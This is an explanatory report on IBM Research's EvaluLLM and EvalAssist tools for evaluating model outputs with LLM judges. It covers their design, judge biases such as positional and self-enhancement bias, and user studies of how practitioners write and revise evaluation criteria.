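# EvaluLLM and EvalAssist: IBM Research's tools for evaluating text with language-model judges

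## Why was EvaluLLM built, and what did its first users ask for?

EvaluLLM and EvalAssist are two IBM Research tools for evaluating text written by large language models (LLMs). The user describes in plain language what a good text should be like (the criterion), and a language model (the LLM judge) evaluates the texts against it. The tools are intended for data scientists, engineers and others who build products on language models and have to decide which model or prompt wording works best.

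Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) presented EvaluLLM, the earlier of the two tools, in March at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI), in a three-page demonstration paper titled *EvaluLLM*. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reported the findings about its users in August, at a workshop of the ACL conference on computational linguistics. Much the same team went on to build EvalAssist, which was demonstrated at the AAAI conference in 2025 (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, *EvalAssist*). A workshop paper from the same year, also titled *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025), traces the newer tool's design goals back to the work on EvaluLLM.

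### The case for a language model as judge

The older automatic scores compare a system's output with a reference, a text supplied as the right answer. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE does something similar for summaries. Both suit tasks where good answers look alike, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that valid answers to an open-ended request may be worded very differently. If the reference headline is "Storm shuts airport", even a good alternative such as "Flights halted as gale hits" scores zero because the two share no words.

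How poorly the scores match human ratings depends on the task. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) reports figures for writing sentences that mix two languages. The best reference-based score had a correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An LLM judge reached 0.35, which is still too weak to rely on.

People can grade the outputs instead, and human grading is still the standard researchers check other methods against. It is slow, though, and as IBM's abstract for *EvaluLLM* points out, a team has to pay for it again whenever the requirements change. The burden remained two years later, when van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, cited a study of Microsoft teams in which manual testing took up 76.6 per cent of the effort.

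An LLM judge works quickly and needs no reference text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the idea popular with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had GPT-4 judge chatbot answers, including answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

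A judge can work in two ways, which the IBM papers call judgement strategies. In direct assessment, it rates each output alone by choosing an option from a rubric, such as Yes or No. In pairwise comparison, it chooses which of two outputs better meets the criterion. After many comparisons, each output or model has a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.

Judges also have biases, three of which matter for these tools. Positional bias is a tendency to be influenced by the order of the outputs or of the options in a rubric. Zheng and colleagues gave three models pairs of very similar answers and swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 per cent and Claude-v1 in 24 per cent. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Newer judges generally do better, but their results vary. In *Reliability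 without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. The rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first position differed from 50 per cent by 0.2 percentage points, and the rate for the small model Qwen 3 8B differed by 19.2.

Verbosity bias, a preference for longer texts whatever their quality, has declined more. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded versions 91 per cent of the time, GPT-4 only 9 per cent. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) covers fifteen judges and reports almost no bias in the most capable models but a strong bias in cheap ones, so anyone who picks a judge on price still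 has a reason to check for it.

Self-enhancement bias is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself, and the evidence for it has grown stronger. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 give itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than humans did, but they had too little data to decide whether the bias was real. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Because the study compares rankings of the same answer, a model cannot appear biased merely by writing well.

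### How EvaluLLM worked

EvaluLLM took its users through three stages: Build, Review and Inspect.

In Build, the user chose a dataset and wrote a task prompt, the instruction that every model under comparison would receive. Names in curly brackets marked where the tool should insert material from the dataset, such as the text of an article. The user then selected the models to compare and another model to act as judge, and typed the criterion into an empty text box. The team deliberately gave the box no structure, to see what people would write and where they would need help. When the user clicked "Run Evaluation", the models generated their outputs and the judge compared them.

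Review ranked the models by win rate on a leaderboard. With three models and ten articles, for example, each article yields three pairs of outputs, so the judge makes 30 comparisons and each model takes part in 20. A model that wins 14 of its 20 has a win rate of 70 per cent. A chart beside the leaderboard showed the wins and losses by opponent.

In Inspect, users could check the judge's preferences against their own. The tool showed the competing outputs for an input, and the user picked the best. In what Pan and colleagues call a blind review, the tool hid the models' names so that a model's reputation would not sway the choice. After each pick, it revealed the names and updated an agreement score, which measures how well the judge's preferences match the user's. Users could also open any comparison and read the judge's stated reasons. A low score was a signal to rewrite the criterion or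 change the judge, and then run the evaluation again.

An agreement score can mislead because two raters will sometimes match by luck. Norman and colleagues found that judges that matched human choices about 85 per cent of the time on MT-Bench scored only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa. This measure adjusts for chance matches, with 0 meaning no better than luck and 1 meaning perfect agreement. When a user has blind-reviewed only a handful of headlines, one more pick can also change the agreement score a lot.

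EvaluLLM compared texts in pairs and offered no direct assessment, for reasons that Pan and colleagues take from Zheng and colleagues. A judge that grades one answer at a time may miss small differences between two good ones. Its scores are also likely to shift more than pairwise preferences do when the judge model changes. Choosing between two texts is a simpler decision than scoring one on a scale, and the tool could build a ranking from many such choices without a complicated scoring formula.

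The price is the number of decisions. To compare every output with every other, N outputs need

N(N − 1)/2

comparisons for each input. Three outputs need 3 and ten need 45. One of the data scientists whom Pan and colleagues interviewed imagined five models with 20 configurations each, 100 combinations in all, and wanted the judge to run on every one and report back: "Which are the three that are actually worth looking at?" That would take 4,950 comparisons per input. On a dataset of 1,000 inputs it comes to 4.95 million, where direct assessment would need 100,000 judgements, and running each pair in both orders to catch positional bias doubles the bill. There is a cheaper form of pairwise comparison. AlpacaEval, an earlier evaluation system, compares each output with a single reference output, so the work grows only in step with N. EvaluLLM compared the outputs with one another.

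### What eight practitioners asked for

Pan and colleagues used the working prototype in interviews with eight people at a large technology company. Most were data scientists, and all had evaluated language models in their own projects within the past year. Each participant shared a screen and thought aloud while setting up the same task, which was to find the best model for writing headlines for news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. The test set had ten examples. Two of the researchers analyzed the transcripts separately, then merged their findings into nine themes, grouped under use cases, criteria and workflow.

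EvaluLLM did not fully fit the way its users worked. It sent the same prompt to every model, but experienced users tailor their prompts to each model. Their teams also usually started with one or two well-regarded models, not a wide field, and improved the results by changing prompts and settings, so they needed to compare setups. A technical manager described using GPT-4 as a baseline and watching how close other models came, which requires one comparison per candidate rather than a tournament. Clients often could not say what a good result would be, and priorities shifted during a project from testing whether the idea worked at all to monitoring a live product.

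Participants liked the freedom of an empty text box for writing criteria, but many wanted structured templates that they could adapt. "A freeform text box is too simple," said the same manager. Without a template, participants often named a criterion, defined it and attached a score, which is roughly the structure a template would have given them. They also wanted separate results for each criterion. A single win rate does not show trade-offs, such as when a headline is lively but inaccurate. Van der Maden and colleagues found a similar problem when they interviewed 19 practitioners from a range of organisations, who could collect evaluation results but often could not work out from them what to fix.

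Participants expected to rewrite a criterion several times, but EvaluLLM made this harder by asking for the criterion before it had generated any outputs. One participant struggled to describe a good headline without having seen any. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call the underlying problem criteria drift, meaning that people's criteria change as they see and grade more outputs. They watched nine practitioners use a different evaluation tool, EvalGen, mostly to check a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of failure, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

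If Shankar and colleagues are right, showing people a few outputs first helps but does not stop their criteria from changing. Their participants kept revising their criteria after grading some outputs, and a few went back to change earlier grades. The researchers doubted that the criteria would settle with more time, because people were adapting their standards to the particular outputs in front of them. The study was too small and short to settle that question, with nine people in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. But it does mean that an agreement score compares the judge with human standards that change as people grade.

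Participants' requests about workflow mostly concerned money, time and trust. Even with ten examples, they had to wait for the models to respond, and they wanted to try a criterion on a small subset before paying for a full run. One data scientist planned to adjust the judge until it agreed with human graders well enough and then "let it go wild". A lead software engineer wanted the tool to "tell me when to quit". Participants also wanted to see agreement immediately, while they were still reviewing, and to have the tool suggest changes to the criterion.

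Participants also wanted to see the exact prompt that the judge received. Some had shown why this was needed by typing a full step-by-step evaluation procedure into a text box meant only for the criterion. Several already knew about judge biases and worried about a model judging a comparison that included its own output. An AI engineer noticed that IBM's Granite model always seemed to appear first and Flan-UL-2 second, and asked, "Does the system randomly switch positions?"

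From the interviews and from other research, Pan and colleagues drew nine recommendations for tools of this kind:

1. Let users refine a criterion on a small, representative sample before a full run.
2. Offer templates that users can edit, weight, save and share.
3. Show at once how a change to the criterion changes the verdicts.
4. Flag criteria that conflict and human judgements that contradict one another.
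5. Support comparisons of prompts and settings as well as models.
6. Make use of reference answers as a project accumulates them.
7. Show the judge's prompt and explain its verdicts.
8. Counter bias, for instance by swapping the order of outputs and calling a tie when the verdict changes.
9. Automate more of the work, such as drawing criteria out of the task prompt, and have a person review the suggestions.

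Participants explicitly asked for templates, trial runs and a way to see the prompt. The consistency checker is based more on the team's reading of other research than on any of the nine themes. The paper illustrates several of the ideas with design sketches, which no participant had tried.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the study had eight participants and one dataset, and that the tool was a proof of concept that could not yet serve a large number of users. The task was comparing headlines, which are short enough to read several at a glance, so the sessions provide little evidence about judging long reports or answers that need fact-checking. The interviews recorded what experienced people wanted after one session with the tool. Only a test of the requested features could show whether a template or a trial run leads anyone to a better criterion.

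## How does EvalAssist turn a written criterion into a judgement?

In a paper for UIST, a 2025 conference on user-interface research, Ashktorab and colleagues set out five design goals for EvalAssist.

| Goal | EvaluLLM | EvalAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Separate generation from evaluation | Sent one prompt to every model and judged the results | Users bring outputs that they produced elsewhere |
| Reduce the cost | Had no trial run | Users try a criterion on a few outputs, then export it for the full dataset |
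| Support several judges | Users chose one model as judge | Users choose from a longer list, which includes specialised judges, and can add their own |
| Show bias | Had no indicator | A red flag marks verdicts that change with the order |
| Offer both judgement strategies | Pairwise comparison only | Direct assessment or pairwise comparison |

Importing outputs suits teams whose systems are too complicated to rebuild inside an evaluation tool. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a model answers from documents found by a search step. Importing outputs also removes the old complaint that every model received the same prompt. But EvalAssist's web application ranks individual outputs, whereas EvaluLLM's leaderboard ranked models, so users who want to find the best model have to keep track of which one wrote each output. The tool also cannot warn them when a judge is grading its own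 output.

EvalAssist dropped EvaluLLM's blind review. Users can now enter an expected result for each output by choosing one of the rubric's options or, in pairwise comparison, a rank. The tool then shows whether the judge agreed. This is quicker, but users can change an expected result after reading the judge's verdict and explanation. If they do, the judge is no longer being compared with an independent opinion.

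### What is still missing, and what is new

The current documentation suggests that EvalAssist meets only some of the nine recommendations from the EvaluLLM interviews. Its user guide doesn't describe any check for conflicting criteria or contradictory human judgements, or any way to extract criteria from a task prompt. Ashktorab and colleagues leave grading against reference answers to future work, although a user could paste a reference into the task context. EvalAssist flags a verdict that changes with presentation order, whereas Pan and colleagues had suggested calling a tie. Participants in the UIST study could not see the judge's prompt. The Python package can return the prompt with the results, but the guide doesn't mention a way to view it in the web application.

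Weighted criteria are also available only in Python. According to EvalAssist's judge documentation, users can combine several direct-assessment criteria into one score between 0 and 1. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and liveliness 0.3, a lively but inaccurate headline scores 0.3. Marking accuracy as required lowers the score to 0. The results also list each criterion separately, as EvaluLLM's users had wanted.

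Ashktorab and colleagues describe EvalAssist as the first tool to offer both judgement strategies and the only one with a user interface that flags positional bias. They also say that other such tools limit users to a single judge. The other tools they discuss include EvalLM, EvalGen and ChainForge, which all combine evaluation with work on prompts.

The statement about judges is wrong. ChainForge, an open-source visual tool for testing prompts, lets users choose the model that scores the outputs, and so did EvaluLLM. The claim about strategies is better supported. EvalGen, which grew out of ChainForge, passes or fails each output separately. EvalLM comes closer, because it sets the outputs of two prompts side by side and has a model score both on the user's criteria, but it does not let users switch between a rubric and a ranking by win rate. The claim about bias flags is plausible for these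 three tools, but the UIST paper's own review of earlier work says only that "many" existing tools fail to flag such biases.

### From criterion to verdict

Suppose a user wants to check a summary of a news article by direct assessment. The user first pastes the article into the task context and gives it a name, such as "article", that the criterion can refer to. The output can also have a name, such as "summary".

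The user next enters the criterion, which has a title, a description and a set of options. The description is often a question, such as "Does the summary cover the main point of the article?" The options might be Yes and No or a longer scale, and each can have a note on when it applies. A pairwise criterion needs only the title and description. The user then pastes in the summary, selects a judge and clicks "Evaluate".

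EvalAssist now sends the judge a chain of prompts. The first gives the judge the article, the summary, the criterion and its options, and has it write a brief assessment that keeps to the criterion. The idea comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another prompt has the judge condense the assessment into the explanation the user sees. For the final choice, the judge receives the criterion and options again, with its assessment still in the conversation, and must check its answer against that assessment.

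The prompt for the explanation contains the assessment but not the final choice. If the judge writes a critical assessment and then chooses Yes, the user sees a critical explanation next to a Yes. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the verdict. A well-written explanation doesn't prove that the judge followed it.

Some specialised judges need only one prompt because their developers trained them to evaluate. One is Prometheus 2, an open model that writes feedback and then picks a score. Another is IBM's Granite Guardian, which checks for harms and risks in users' messages and models' replies, and for claims that the retrieved documents do not support.

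### Choosing an answer by its probability

The papers differ on how EvalAssist gets the final answer. The AAAI paper by Desmond and colleagues and the UIST paper both describe choosing the answer by its probability instead of letting the judge write it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. EvalAssist tries each option as the judge's answer and selects the one with the highest probability.

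Here is an example with invented numbers. After writing its assessment, the judge gives these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

| Next token | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| No | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | not considered |

EvalAssist chooses Yes. Software usually works with the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking because a higher probability always has a higher logarithm. Options such as "Mostly accurate" and "Mostly inaccurate" start with the same word, so the method in the UIST paper moves on to the next token when the first does not distinguish them.

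The probability method always returns an answer from the user's list, whereas a judge that writes its own answer might return "Partly" or add a paragraph where the software expects one word. The method takes more computation because the system has to run the model on every option, which means five runs for a five-point scale. It also doesn't correct errors in the written assessment, so if the assessment misrepresents the article, the judge will still choose a valid option, but it will be the wrong one.

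The probabilities also provide a rough measure of certainty. In the example, Yes has 0.54 of the 0.90 that the two options share, or 60 per cent, so the judge favours Yes only slightly. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) developed a more thorough test in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which EvalAssist's website lists among the project's publications. Their method has the judge write an assessment for each possible rating, then measures the probability of every rating after each assessment. If the same rating is the most probable after every assessment, the judge's uncertainty is low. They found that verdicts with low uncertainty were more often correct. A judge can still be certain and wrong, and the test needs much more computation when there are many options because it pairs every assessment with every rating.

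Choosing the most likely option also ignores the probabilities of the other options. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that averaging a judge's scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better than taking its top answer. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.40 to a score of 3, 0.35 to a 4 and 0.25 to a 5. The top answer is 3, but the average is 3.85, which reflects the combined probability of 0.60 that the judge assigns to scores above 3.

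Wang and colleagues also found that written reasoning before the verdict can concentrate the probabilities on a single answer, often with worse results. EvalAssist always asks its general-purpose judges for an assessment first, which gives users something to check but may make the judges look more certain than they should.

### What the released version does

The released version appears to have the judge write its answer. Ashktorab and colleagues describe it that way in their 2025 workshop paper, as does the user guide, last edited in July 2025. The main judge in the Python package, DirectJudge, prompts the model to reply in a fixed machine-readable format. If the reply breaks the format or names an option that does not exist, the software returns the error to the model for correction, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the software picks an option at random.

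None of these documents mentions log probabilities. A likely reason for the change is that the probability method works only if the system can read the model's probabilities, and the released tool connects to many outside providers, including OpenAI and Azure, which may not all provide them. The UIST paper says EvalAssist can fall back on written answers when probabilities are unavailable.

In large runs, the random fallback can hide failed evaluations. With a Yes/No rubric, a random pick will match the user's expected result about half the time, so if 10 evaluations in 100 fail, about five of them will look like agreement.

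Certainty scores have also become less prominent. The UIST paper lists them among the results of direct assessment, but the package's documentation lists certainty only for pairwise results. The team uses positional bias as its measure of uncertainty in the workshop paper.

### Four summaries of a dress

Ashktorab and colleagues illustrate both strategies with four summaries of an article about an auction, at which a dress that Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind* sold for $137,000. Four summaries make six pairs, and each summary appears in three of them. The user also entered the expected results. The judge's results were:

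| Summary | Pairwise wins | Win rate | Direct assessment | User expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: leaves out the price | 1 of 3 | 33% | No | No, third |
| 2: gives the price and the place | 3 of 3 | 100% | No | Yes, first |
| 3: garbles its sentences | 0 of 3 | 0% | No | No, fourth |
| 4: gives the price but not the auction house | 2 of 3 | 67% | No | No, second |

In pairwise comparison, the judge's ranking matched the user's exactly. In direct assessment, the judge rejected all four summaries, including the one that had won all its comparisons. Its explanation was that summary 2 merely copied the article's first two paragraphs and repeated itself. The two results are compatible because the best of four summaries can still be bad. A team can use the ranking to choose the best of several outputs, but it needs a rubric to decide whether any of them is fit to publish.

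To check for positional bias, EvalAssist repeats every comparison with the two summaries in the opposite order. That makes twelve judgements, each of which takes several model calls. The verdict is consistent if, for example, the judge picks summary 2 over summary 4 in both orders. If the judge picks whichever comes first, its choice changes with the order, and the tool flags the result in red. In direct assessment, the tool changes the order of the options instead, for example from Yes/No to No/Yes. The user guide advises people not to trust a flagged result, and to try another judge or reword the criterion.

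The released package also has a pairwise judge that compares all the responses in a single model call. The user guide still describes comparing every pair, so the number of model calls a ranking takes depends on which judge the user runs.

### What the swap can and cannot detect

Swapping the order of the texts detects inconsistency, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer summary will choose the same text in both orders and never trigger the flag. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference for either position, so a user with a judge like this may rarely see the flag, and its absence is little evidence that the verdicts are right.

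A flag can also appear without positional bias, because language models often vary their answers to the same prompt. Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), therefore measured how often judges repeated a verdict on an identical prompt, as well as how often they kept it after a swap. They tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations and concluded that chance did not explain the positional bias they found. The bias varied between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. A team should therefore expect the most flags on close pairs, which are also where it most needs a judge's help.

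EvalAssist's basic check runs each order once, which is too few runs to tell a preference for the answer shown first from random variation. A separate self-consistency setting repeats evaluations, which takes more model calls. The 2024 version of *Judging the Judges* adds that a more consistent judge is not always a fairer one, meaning one that favours neither position. When a judge's verdict does change with the order, it may nearly always favour the answer in the same position.

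### How well the judges did

Desmond and colleagues compared human ratings on several datasets with those of EvalAssist's judges, which used models from the Granite, Llama, Mixtral, Prometheus and GPT-4 families. No judge was best on every task. The judges did better on simple criteria than on those that needed more nuance. They tended to score lower than people did on complex criteria, but people also agreed less with one another on these. Pairwise comparison generally gave better results than direct assessment.

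The paper gives no figures for these differences, so readers cannot tell whether they were large enough to matter. Pairwise comparison may also have been an easier test, because a judge that guesses at random will be right half the time when choosing between two summaries but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. Unless the team corrected for this, a higher raw score for pairwise comparison does not show that the judge evaluated the texts better.

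The models are also old by now. The UIST version offered two sizes of Llama 3, an early Mixtral model and Prometheus 2. Unitxt, the open-source evaluation library that runs EvalAssist's judges, has a longer list. That list, in the code file *llm as judge constants* on Hugging Face, ranges from the small Granite 3.0 2B to Llama 3.1 405B and includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Users can add newer models themselves. The published benchmarks did not include those models, so Desmond and colleagues' advice to try several judges on one's own task applies to them as well.

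### From trial to full run

Once a criterion works on the trial examples, the user can download it as Python code or as a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. The notebook contains the criterion and the code to run it through Unitxt on a full dataset. The main saving over EvaluLLM is that the user rewrites the criterion on a handful of examples before paying for thousands of judgements. A small sample may miss cases that cause trouble later, but the web application can also generate synthetic test data.

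IBM has released both the judges and the web application as open source. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, announced the release as part of its work on trust and safety evaluation. Users can install EvalAssist on their own computers and connect it to a commercial provider or a local model. PyPI (2025), the main public index of Python packages, lists frequent updates from June 2025, with version 1.0.0 on 28 October and version 1.0.5 on 28 November. Version 1.0.5 was still the newest in May 2026.

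More than 700 people inside IBM had used EvalAssist before its public release. That figure is good evidence that people wanted such a tool, but it doesn't measure how often the tool's judges were right or whether the criteria improved.

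## What did 15 practitioners do when they used EvalAssist?

Ashktorab and colleagues tested EvalAssist with 15 IBM employees to learn how people revise a criterion and whether the judgement strategy makes a difference. Most were engineers or research scientists, and all had evaluated models before. The team recruited them through Slack announcements and from people who had already used EvalAssist, so some may already have liked the tool.

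Each participant worked on three tasks:

- Summaries: decide what makes one summary of a news article preferable to another.
- Emails: judge how inclusive several invitations to an office Christmas party are. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written them.
- HR answers: judge whether a chatbot's answers are faithful to a reference document. One question was about using a corporate credit card to upgrade a work trip to business class.

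Everyone did each task once by direct assessment and once by pairwise comparison, for a total of 90 sessions. In each session, participants wrote a criterion, ran the judge and revised the criterion until they were satisfied. They then rated the judge, its explanations and their own effort on five-point scales. Because the same people used both strategies, a difference between the strategies cannot come from one group being more careful. The team varied the order of the tasks because someone who has already defined what makes an email inclusive may have less work to do the second time.

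The four judges on offer (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Prometheus 2) date from 2024 or just before. The study's findings about them could easily be out of date, even if its findings about people still hold.

### More runs under direct assessment

Participants ran 131 evaluations in total. They ran significantly more with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison, by an average of 0.72 per session (F(1,14) = 12.64, p = 0.003). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the strategy had no effect.

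That gap is large for sessions this short. Participants ran 131 evaluations over 90 sessions, or about 1.5 per session, so a difference of 0.72 implies roughly 1.8 for direct assessment and 1.1 for pairwise comparison. These averages are calculated from the published figures. If every session had at least one evaluation, participants reran the judge about 37 times in the 45 direct-assessment sessions and only about four times in the 45 pairwise ones, so the study shows little about how people refine a pairwise criterion.

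The estimate depends on the total number of evaluations, which an earlier manuscript of the paper gives as 131 in one place and 196 in another, with no explanation of the difference. The published abstract gives 131. If the total were 196, the averages would be about 2.5 and 1.8, and pairwise users would have revised their work fairly often.

Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people ran more direct assessments because they felt more engaged and in control. Another possible reason is that they found direct assessment harder. A rubric has more parts to get wrong, and when the judge answers No to a summary the user likes, the user has an obvious disagreement to fix. A ranking gives the user less to object to, and one participant remarked that its order can sometimes change and still be correct.

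The ratings of mental effort are weak evidence against difficulty as the reason for the extra runs, since they did not differ significantly between the strategies (F(1,14) = 3.02, p = 0.10). But a study of 15 people can easily miss a modest difference. It is also unclear whether the extra runs improved the criteria, because the team did not test the final criteria on outputs participants had not seen.

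### What participants changed

In direct assessment, the most common revision was to make the definition more specific (37 per cent), followed by a change of judge (18 per cent). One participant began by asking that the email mention several cultures and holidays, then added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive" instead of terms from a single culture. Another cut the options from "Absolutely, Somewhat, No" to Yes and No, while a third expanded Yes and No into four grades from Excellent to Poor. In the HR task, one participant changed only the judge and the options.

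Trying another judge is reasonable, since IBM's tests found no judge that was best at everything, but it can also produce agreement by luck. Suppose a user has four outputs and a Yes/No rubric. A judge that guesses at random has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four expected results. If the user tries four such judges, the chance that at least one matches all four is about 23 per cent. Real judges do better than guessing, but a perfect match on four outputs is still weak evidence of how well a judge will do on the next thousand.

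Participants also wrote criteria that did not fit the format. In pairwise comparison, some told the judge to review each summary independently, though the task was to compare them. Others wrote if-then rules, or gave examples of good and bad answers where the tool expected definitions of the options. Ashktorab and colleagues report that these approaches led to worse results and partly blame the tool, which did not show users how it would process what they typed.

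### What is an inclusive email?

The email task shows how differently people can understand one word. One invitation announced a "Multicultural Holiday Celebration" with Christmas trees, Hanukkah menorahs, Kwanzaa candle holders and Diwali lamps, and asked guests to bring a gift under $20. The table applies four participants' criteria to that email. The verdicts in the last column come from reading each criterion literally and are not results from the study.

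| What "inclusive" meant | What the criterion required | The multicultural invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Mention the different cultures and holidays | Passes |
| Neutrality | Mention no specific gender, race, ethnicity or culture | Fails |
| Fairness | Favour no religion and avoid denominational words | Fails, because it names religious holidays |
| Affordability | Keep any price within a $40 limit | Passes |

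Two colleagues could each refine a criterion until the judge agreed with them every time, and still get opposite verdicts on this email, because a judge in EvalAssist is always matched to one user's opinion. A company that wants to screen its invitations has to decide what it means by "inclusive" before it checks how well a judge applies the word, so Ashktorab and colleagues recommend involving everyone with a stake in the result.

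Participants differed in similar ways on the other tasks. For summaries, some cared most about accuracy and others about grammar, and one wanted a length of about 20 per cent of the original article. In the HR task, the team had asked for a criterion about faithfulness to the document. One participant instead asked whether the employee had claimed only the fare that company policy allows, which concerns the employee's conduct more than the chatbot's answer.

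### Criteria that fit one example too well

As participants tried to get the judge to agree with them, they tended to write criteria that suited only the example they were working on. The clearest case is a criterion from the summary task that required a description of the dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. This may work well for summaries of the article used in the task, but it would fail every good summary of any other article.

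The set-up encouraged this, because each session gave the participant several outputs but only one article, email request or HR question. Adding a detail to the criterion could improve agreement on those outputs, but the participant had no way to see whether the criterion would fail on a different article. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the user overfits the criterion by hand. Criteria drift makes this more likely, because people adapt their standards to the outputs they happen to see.

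A smaller group had the opposite problem. They wrote criteria such as "The email is inclusive" or "Which is the best summary?" without defining "inclusive" or "best". Users can apply a vague criterion to any article, but its meaning depends on the judge, so switching judges may change the standard without their noticing. Ashktorab and colleagues warn that vague criteria can also give poor results. They didn't measure how much either problem affects evaluations, which would have required running the criteria on new examples.

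### When the user moves towards the judge

The results do not support Ashktorab and colleagues' conclusion that users agreed with judges more in direct assessment. Participants indicated after each task whether they agreed with the judge, and the team tested for effects of both strategy and task. They report only a marginal effect of task (F(2,28) = 2.73, p = 0.08), which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest gap, between the HR answers and the emails, was also marginal.

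A more serious problem with the agreement figures is that they can rise without any improvement in the judge. Some participants changed their expected results to match the judge's verdicts, often because its explanation had convinced them. In the Vivien Leigh example, the judge's verdict differed from the user's expected result only for the second summary. If the user changes that expected result from Yes to No, agreement rises from three out of four to four out of four.

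Users are sometimes right to change their assessment to match the judge's. One participant said that the judge had been "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric" and had exposed gaps in a hasty assessment. In their conference slides, Ashktorab and colleagues present such changes of mind as part of "better human-AI alignment". But a user can also abandon a correct answer because the judge's explanation is fluent, and the agreement score rises in both cases.

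The effect can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations by theme, either unaided or after seeing a language model's suggested labels. The researchers then scored GPT-4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

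The effect may be smaller in EvalAssist. The crowdworkers saw the suggestions before they had labelled anything, whereas an EvalAssist user judges by their own criterion and can enter an expected result first. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that people who know the subject better might be less swayed by the suggestions. Still, the effect can occur whenever a person sees the model's answer before settling on a final one.

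Users would avoid this influence if they graded everything before seeing the judge's verdict. Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, recommends against relying on this method alone, because people then have to apply a complex criterion without help and often disagree. EvalAssist could keep its explanations and also record the user's first expected result. A team would then see how much of the agreement came from users changing their minds.

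### Explanations, trust and bias flags

Participants found explanations more helpful in direct assessment than in pairwise comparison, by 0.73 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.008). The layout may be the reason. Direct assessment showed the explanation next to each verdict, while pairwise comparison put explanations in a pop-up that users opened by clicking on a result. Users then had to read several explanations to understand one ranking, and participants said they often overlooked them. Because strategy and layout changed together, the study does not show which of them lowered the ratings. Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge the design problem and suggest making pairwise explanations shorter and easier to find.

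The same problem affects the number of evaluations. Participants used explanations to decide how to improve a criterion, so hiding them may have given pairwise users fewer reasons to run another evaluation.

Trust in the judge did not differ significantly between strategies or tasks. The team concludes that people trusted both strategies equally, but a study of 15 people is too small to establish that. In their comments, participants said they trusted a judge when its verdicts matched their own or its explanations made sense. One lost trust because the model "was opinionated" and did not enforce the criterion. Mental effort did depend on the task (F(2,28) = 9.41, p = 0.0008). Summaries took more effort than HR answers, perhaps because they were judged on "preference", which gives the user less guidance than faithfulness to a document.

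Positional bias appeared in 35 per cent of evaluations. Participants rated the bias indicator as more helpful when it flagged something, and some then simplified or reworded the criterion. Current judges would probably trigger the indicator less often. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of answers and counted the verdicts that changed, after subtracting the changes expected by chance. Among older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 verdicts in 100 and GPT-4o changed 21, while none of five judges from 2026 changed more than 6. These figures are not directly comparable with the 35 per cent, because an evaluation in EvalAssist covers several verdicts and the tool does not subtract the changes expected by chance.

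### Which strategy people preferred

At the end, seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said it depended on the task or that they would combine the two. The seven-to-four split is weak evidence of a general preference for direct assessment, because if those 11 people had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that wide would occur more than half the time.

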